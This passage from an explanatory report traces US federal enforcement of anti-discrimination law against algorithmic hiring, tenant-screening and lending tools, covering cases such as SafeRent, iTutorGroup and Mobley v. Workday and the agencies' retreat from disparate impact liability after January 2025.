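SafeRent asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act applies only to landlords, who make the final decision. The government disagreed in the Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023). The Act makes it illegal to deny someone a home, or otherwise make one unavailable, because of race, and it does not limit that ban to landlords. The government wrote that the Act's language "plainly focuses on prohibited acts, not specific actors", as quoted in Law360's *Feds Say Tenant Screener Is Subject to Fair Housing Act* (2023). This reading makes most sense when a landlord rejects everyone below a set score, because the landlord may not know what went into the score and only the screening company can change the formula.

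The brief also dealt with how much evidence of disparate impact applicants must offer at the start of a case. Such evidence is hard to gather for any proprietary score, because applicants can rarely examine the formula until a judge lets the case proceed.

In July 2023 the judge ruled that the Act applied to SafeRent (Dixon 2023, *Judge Says Tenant Screening Co. Subject To Fair Housing Act*). The judge agreed with the government, but the women's lawyers had made the same argument. That same month, a federal judge in Connecticut held a trial over a different screening product from the same business and found the company not liable under the Act, because the landlord had controlled the decision. The government's reading therefore had support in court but was far from settled law.

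SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an outside organization had validated the score. The applicants and their lawyers won those terms, and the Justice Department was never a party to the case.

### The Biden robocalls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice to tell them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls. The League of Women Voters and several voters sued Kramer and the companies that transmitted them.

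Clarke's division filed a statement of interest in the suit in July 2024. The suit relied on Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people over voting. The division argued that the section covers more than threats of violence, and that robocalls can violate it by deceiving people about the consequences of voting. The call falsely suggested that voting in the primary would use up a person's vote in November, so a voter who believed it would have had a reason to stay home.

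AI made the impersonation cheap and convincing, but the legal argument would have been the same if Kramer had hired a good mimic. Another agency, the Federal Communications Commission, imposed the main penalty, fining Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under its caller ID rules. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

### What the EEOC told employers

Burrows launched the EEOC's Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative in October 2021. The EEOC set up an internal working group, held sessions with employers, vendors and advocates, and promised guidance. Congress never gave the commission power to write binding rules under Title VII, so it could only explain how the law applied to hiring software, persuade companies to comply, or sue.

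The EEOC's first guidance document, in May 2022, dealt with the Americans with Disabilities Act, and Clarke's division published a companion for state and local governments the same day. The EEOC said an employer using hiring software could break the law by failing to offer a reasonable accommodation, such as another format for a test, by rejecting a disabled person who could do the job, or by asking, before making a job offer, questions that reveal a disability.

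One of the EEOC's examples was a video game that tests memory. A blind applicant with an excellent memory would fail it because they could not see the screen. Another example was a chatbot that rejects anyone with a long gap in employment, including an applicant who spent that time in medical treatment.

The commission warned employers not to rely on a vendor's claim that its tool was "bias-free". Vendors usually support such claims by comparing the average scores of racial groups or of men and women. That method, which underlies the four-fifths rule, works poorly for disability because two people with disabilities may have nothing in common that a test would detect. An employer can avoid the problem only by telling applicants how the tool works and letting them ask for an alternative.

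Employers could not pass this duty on to the testing vendor. The EEOC said an employer would likely be responsible if an applicant told the vendor that a medical condition made the test difficult and the vendor did nothing, even if the employer had never heard of the request. In its May 2023 guidance on Title VII, the EEOC took the same approach to disparate impact.

Both documents were technical assistance, which the chair could publish without a vote of the commissioners. A new chair could withdraw them the same way, and the commission took them down in January 2025. The Strategic Enforcement Plan for 2024 to 2028 had more weight inside the agency because the commissioners had voted for it. It gave priority to cases in which employers use AI to target job advertisements, recruit or screen applicants in ways that exclude protected groups.

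### iTutorGroup's age limits

In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the commission, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In early 2020 it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way. One of them discovered the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and getting an interview.

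The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, less than $1,900 for each rejected applicant, and denied wrongdoing. The software only compared an applicant's date of birth with a cutoff that somebody at the company had chosen. It didn't learn from data or make predictions, though many news reports called the case the EEOC's first AI discrimination case.

This made the case easy, because a rule that rejects people for their age is disparate treatment on its face, which the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 forbids. The EEOC did not need statistics or an explanation of why a model had scored some applicants higher. A model trained on a company's past hires might also mark down older people unintentionally, for instance by penalizing early graduation dates. That would be a disparate impact case, and the settlement doesn't show how to prove one.

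### Can the vendor be liable?

*Mobley v. Workday* raises those harder questions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and had been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

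Workday replied that it was only a software supplier and that its customers made the hiring decisions. Federal employment law mainly regulates employers, but it also covers employment agencies and employers' agents. In January 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employer, an employment agency or an employer's agent, but she let him file a new one.

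The EEOC filed a brief supporting his second attempt in April 2024. It argued that, if his allegations were true, Workday could be liable as an employment agency, because it screened and referred applicants; as an indirect employer, because it controlled access to other companies' jobs; or as an agent, because employers had handed it part of their hiring. The commission took no position on whether the allegations were true.

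Lin accepted the agency's third argument in July 2024. Employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which human recruiters used to do, and she saw no reason to treat the delegation differently because software did the work. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which would not make its seller an agent because it only carries out the employer's instructions. She rejected the employment agency theory because Mobley had not alleged that Workday found workers for its customers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

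Her distinction will be difficult to apply. Workday has a good defense when a customer sets a fixed requirement, such as a nursing license, and the software only enforces it. Its defense is weaker when its own model ranks the applicants, because the customer may not know how the ranking works. Vendor liability also matters because a flawed model can reject the same person at a hundred companies, none of which would see the pattern in its own records.

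In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide who were 40 or over and had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the group could be very large. In July 2025 she ruled that the group included applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought in 2024. Both were early rulings, made under a lenient standard, on who could join the case. Neither decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

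## What happened to their position after January 2025?

All four officials were out of office within two weeks of President Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. Their successors narrowed what they were willing to enforce, but did not claim that AI is exempt from existing law. They first took down documents that applied the law to automated systems, and then abandoned disparate impact claims.

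### How the four left office

Trump made Ferguson, who had dissented in the Rytr case, chair of the FTC on inauguration day, and Khan left the commission at the end of the month. Clarke left with the Biden administration, and the Senate confirmed Harmeet Dhillon as head of the Civil Rights Division in April. Trump dismissed Chopra on 1 February, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting director of the CFPB within a week.

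The White House removed Burrows from the EEOC in January, as the ABA Journal reports, although her term as a commissioner ran until 2028. Andrea Lucas, a Republican commissioner, replaced her as chair. Trump removed a second Democrat, which left the EEOC without a quorum for major votes until October 2025. Burrows is now a research scholar at New York University School of Law and still writes about AI in hiring.

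### Did anyone withdraw the joint statement?

None of the four agencies appears to have formally withdrawn the joint statement. The EEOC deleted the web page that held its joint enforcement statements on AI, and the page was still missing on 21 March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). The Justice Department has added a label saying that the content is archived and may be outdated to *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Rights*, its overview of the Civil Rights Division's AI work, and to its announcement of the 2024 joint statement. The FTC's 2023 announcement was still on its website in June 2026, without such a label. The CFPB's list of withdrawn guidance does not include the joint statement.

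The CFPB and the Justice Department formally withdrew a different joint statement from 2023, on lending to noncitizens. According to JD Supra's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers*, they thought it might have misled lenders into believing ECOA restricts them from considering immigration status. They could have withdrawn the AI statement too, but this would have had little effect because its closing note had already disclaimed any legal force. The detailed guidance behind the AI statement was more useful to companies.

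### The guidance that disappeared

On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to review everything they had done under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Labor Department took down its best practices for employers that week, and the EEOC removed its AI documents on 27 January, including Burrows's two main guidance documents, on disability and on Title VII. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* lists two more, a tip sheet for workers and a December 2024 fact sheet warning that using wearable devices to track an employee's heart rate or fatigue could violate disability law.

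The EEOC said it was responding to the repeal of Biden's AI orders and wanted its documents to be consistent with Trump's orders, according to TechTarget. This explanation fits the wearables fact sheet better than it fits the two main documents. The EEOC published those in May 2022 and May 2023, before Biden signed his October 2023 AI order, so Trump's instruction to review work done under that order did not obviously cover them.

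Lawyers who represent employers told clients to carry on as before. Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, quoted one who said the guidance documents had largely just explained how existing law applied. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a former management lawyer, thought businesses might be as nervous as civil rights groups, because companies rely on informal guidance when courts have not yet addressed a question. The National Law Review found that by March 2026, the EEOC's only remaining AI material was a page on disability law with a video and several broken links.

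The FTC deleted more than 300 posts from its website in March 2025, most of them from Khan's tenure and critical of large technology and AI companies. It removed more of her AI posts later that year. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that deleting such posts without preserving them could violate federal records law.

The Labor Department, one of the five departments that joined in 2024, also removed its guide to AI for federal contractors and a bulletin on how AI could lead to violations of wage and leave laws. On 21 January 2025, Trump revoked the 1965 executive order that gave the department's contractor office authority over race and sex discrimination by contractors. The office kept its powers over disability and veterans' status, but it could no longer use compliance reviews to check whether a contractor's hiring software excluded people by race or sex.

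The Department of Health and Human Services would have to go through a new rulemaking to repeal its rule on patient care tools, because the rule is binding. The housing department's two guidance documents, the Education Department's examples and Homeland Security's internal policy could be withdrawn without one.

At the CFPB, Vought withdrew 67 documents at once on 12 May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that they included nearly all of Chopra's guidance on algorithms:

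- the 2022 circular on explaining credit denials by complex models
- the 2023 circular on the sample form for those explanations
- the 2022 interpretive rule on digital platforms that target financial advertisements
- a 2024 circular on comparison websites and other intermediaries that steer customers toward particular financial products
- a 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores that outside companies sell to employers

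The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because it was still reviewing which documents to keep, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). ECOA still requires lenders to give reasons, and a consumer can still argue in court that a lender's explanation was too vague. An article by the National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains to lawyers how they can keep using the withdrawn interpretations. But lenders have no current document explaining what the CFPB expects of complex models.

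### The retreat from disparate impact

The agencies could still bring the same cases after the guidance was removed, but Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed them to stop bringing many of them. It set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law that includes it. The president cannot repeal a statute, so the order did not change private parties' rights, but it did control how federal lawyers spent their time.

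The FTC applied the order within three months. In July 2025, it dropped the ECOA discrimination charge from its case against the Asbury car dealerships. The commissioners, all Republicans by then, said they had no evidence of intentional discrimination and could have proceeded only on a disparate impact theory. The EEOC also stopped pursuing disparate impact claims, as Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* describes.

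A year later, the agencies began to argue that much of this liability had never been lawful. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that deleted the "effects test", its term for disparate impact, from its ECOA regulation and added a statement that the Act does not recognize it. Lenders that test their models for unequal results therefore no longer risk a disparate impact case from the CFPB.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII followed on 9 June. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion read the law as covering only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", but did not declare all disparate impact liability void. The opinion proposed three limits: courts should presume that selection procedures are job-related; applicants should have to show that the challenged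 practice itself, and no outside factor, caused the disparity; and any alternative an applicant proposes should have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

These limits would make it very hard to challenge a résumé screener that marks down employment gaps. Under the EEOC's 2023 guidance, the employer had to show that gaps predicted performance in the particular job. A plausible connection, such as skills fading with time, would be enough under the opinion. The applicant would then have to identify a screener that works just as well and excludes fewer women, which is nearly impossible without the vendor's data.

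The presumption also fits poorly with the statute. In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to require the employer to demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that courts should read the law narrowly to avoid a conflict with the Constitution. Executive agencies normally follow its opinions, but judges do not have to.

Its second opinion, on 12 June, concluded that ECOA bans only intentional discrimination. This argument is stronger. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as motives. Two laws meet this test: the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and Title VII, which forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker.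 ECOA has no similar phrase.

Supporters of disparate impact claims in lending can cite a 1976 Senate report, decades of federal regulations and several district court rulings. The FTC replies that Congress adopted the key wording two years before the Senate report, and that none of those courts applied the 2015 test. No appeals court has held that ECOA allows such claims. The same test counts against the government in housing and employment, because the Supreme Court has already found the necessary words in those laws.

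On 7 August 2026, the FTC's two remaining commissioners voted 2-0 for the policy statement on disparate impact and unfair discrimination. Under the statement, the FTC will bring no disparate impact claims under any law and no discrimination claims under Section 5, even for intentional discrimination. It will still bring intentional discrimination cases under ECOA. But if Chopra's hypothetical ride-hailing company deliberately charged women more, the FTC would not treat the prices as an unfair practice.

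Chopra had called Section 5 a gap-filler. In its statement, the FTC now responds that Congress would not have passed a law to fill gaps in civil rights laws it wrote decades later. This argument is weaker than the FTC's point that Section 5 names no protected groups, because a broad ban on unfair practices can cover conduct that later, narrower laws leave out, whether or not Congress foresaw those laws.

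Along with the statement, the FTC announced agreements that eased some compliance obligations for the Napleton and Passport dealerships and for a person formerly associated with Coulter. It had already set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, after the White House told it to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC concluded that the Rytr complaint had not shown that the company broke the law, much as Ferguson had argued in dissent.

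The policy statement does not bind the FTC, which says so in a footnote. Like the joint statement, it announces how the current leaders intend to use their discretion, and a later commission could reverse it by a simple vote.

### The EEOC's guidelines and data

The EEOC is also withdrawing its tools for detecting disparate impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the agency had sent its proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review. If the rescission becomes final, the four-fifths rule will lose its official status, though employers and courts could still use the calculation. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that the same month the agency revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, which matters for AI because background checks are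 among the easiest parts of hiring to automate.

In July 2026, the EEOC's commissioners voted 2-1 to propose ending a reporting requirement that dates from 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, must file yearly counts of their workers by race and sex. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the agency has used the data to set priorities and inform investigations. Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Losing the data would matter less for detecting discrimination by hiring software than for detecting discrimination generally, because the reports count employees, not applicants, and so cannot show how many people a screener rejected. An unusual workforce can still give investigators a reason to ask about those rejections.

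AI remains a formal priority of the EEOC. In March 2026, its Strategic Enforcement Plan for 2024 to 2028 still named algorithmic hiring tools, even though the commission had regained the quorum needed to change the plan. Lucas's stated priorities do not mention AI. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the 2025 executive order makes it difficult for the agency to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. In practice, the plan now covers little more than employers who use software to discriminate on purpose.

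### Does disparate impact law force companies to balance by race?

The government's main argument is that disparate-impact liability gives companies an incentive to discriminate by race. Almost any hiring or lending standard affects some groups more than others. The FTC cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who has offered $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification from a real case that has no disparate impact on any group, and has never had to pay. A company can in theory defend a standard as necessary, but the FTC argues that this defense is so uncertain that the only safe course is to equalize results across groups, which means taking race into account. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, so on this view the government also may not pressure companies to do it.

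The FTC adds that the statistics are unreliable. When agencies do not know people's race, they often estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method with high error rates for some minorities. The FTC also considers disparate impact claims unnecessary, because judges are experienced at recognizing when a neutral policy is a pretext for intentional discrimination.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) replied that the law protects workers of every race and sex and forbids only unjustified disparate impact. She gave the example of a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it had no evidence was relevant to the job. Many of the women had driven trucks successfully. The EEOC settled that case in 2021. To comply, the company needed a test that measured whether people could do the work, and it did not have to balance anything.

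Burrows also rejected the government's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights. That case concerned a state that had intentionally drawn an electoral district by race, whereas Title VII's rules on hiring tests are neutral. She also claimed that the law protects everyone. The FTC cites suggestions that white people and men cannot bring disparate impact claims, but concedes that the question is "not entirely resolved".

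Both sides can find support in the cases the four officials brought or backed. Meta's Variance Reduction System is close to what the government fears, because it evens out audiences by estimated race regardless of whether a difference has a legitimate cause. The trucking case shows that the law can also work as Burrows describes. Neither the FTC nor Burrows offers data on how often employers choose one response over the other. The FTC relies mostly on judges' opinions and legal commentators, and Burrows relies on a single settlement.

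For automated systems, the weakest part of the government's case is its confidence that claims of intentional discrimination are enough. Judges expose pretexts by examining what people knew and wanted. A model that learned from biased records has no motive to expose, and its developer may not know that it disadvantages anyone. Burrows argues that the duty to show that a tool is job-related is one of the few legal incentives to check that it works.

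### What enforcement remains

Federal agencies can still bring cases over intentional discrimination, like the one against iTutorGroup. The FTC still polices false claims about AI. In April 2025, for example, it accused Workado of advertising a tool as 98 percent accurate at detecting AI-written text when testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general writing.

Private lawsuits are now the main way to bring disparate impact claims under federal law. *Mobley v. Workday* does not depend on the EEOC's support, but few rejected applicants can afford a case like it.

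States have written their own rules, which the National Law Review compared in March 2026. The standards differ, and a company that hires in California, Illinois, Texas and Colorado must meet all four. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, cover disparate impact and extend liability to AI vendors that act as employers' agents. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intended it. Texas requires proof of intent and specifies that disparate impact alone is not enough. Colorado's law, which was then due to take effect in June 2026, requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

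Trump has also moved against some of these laws. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and singled out Colorado's law for criticism.

State and local rules also need someone to enforce them. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. The responsible department received two complaints in the first two years. When state auditors examined the websites of 32 employers, they found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed.
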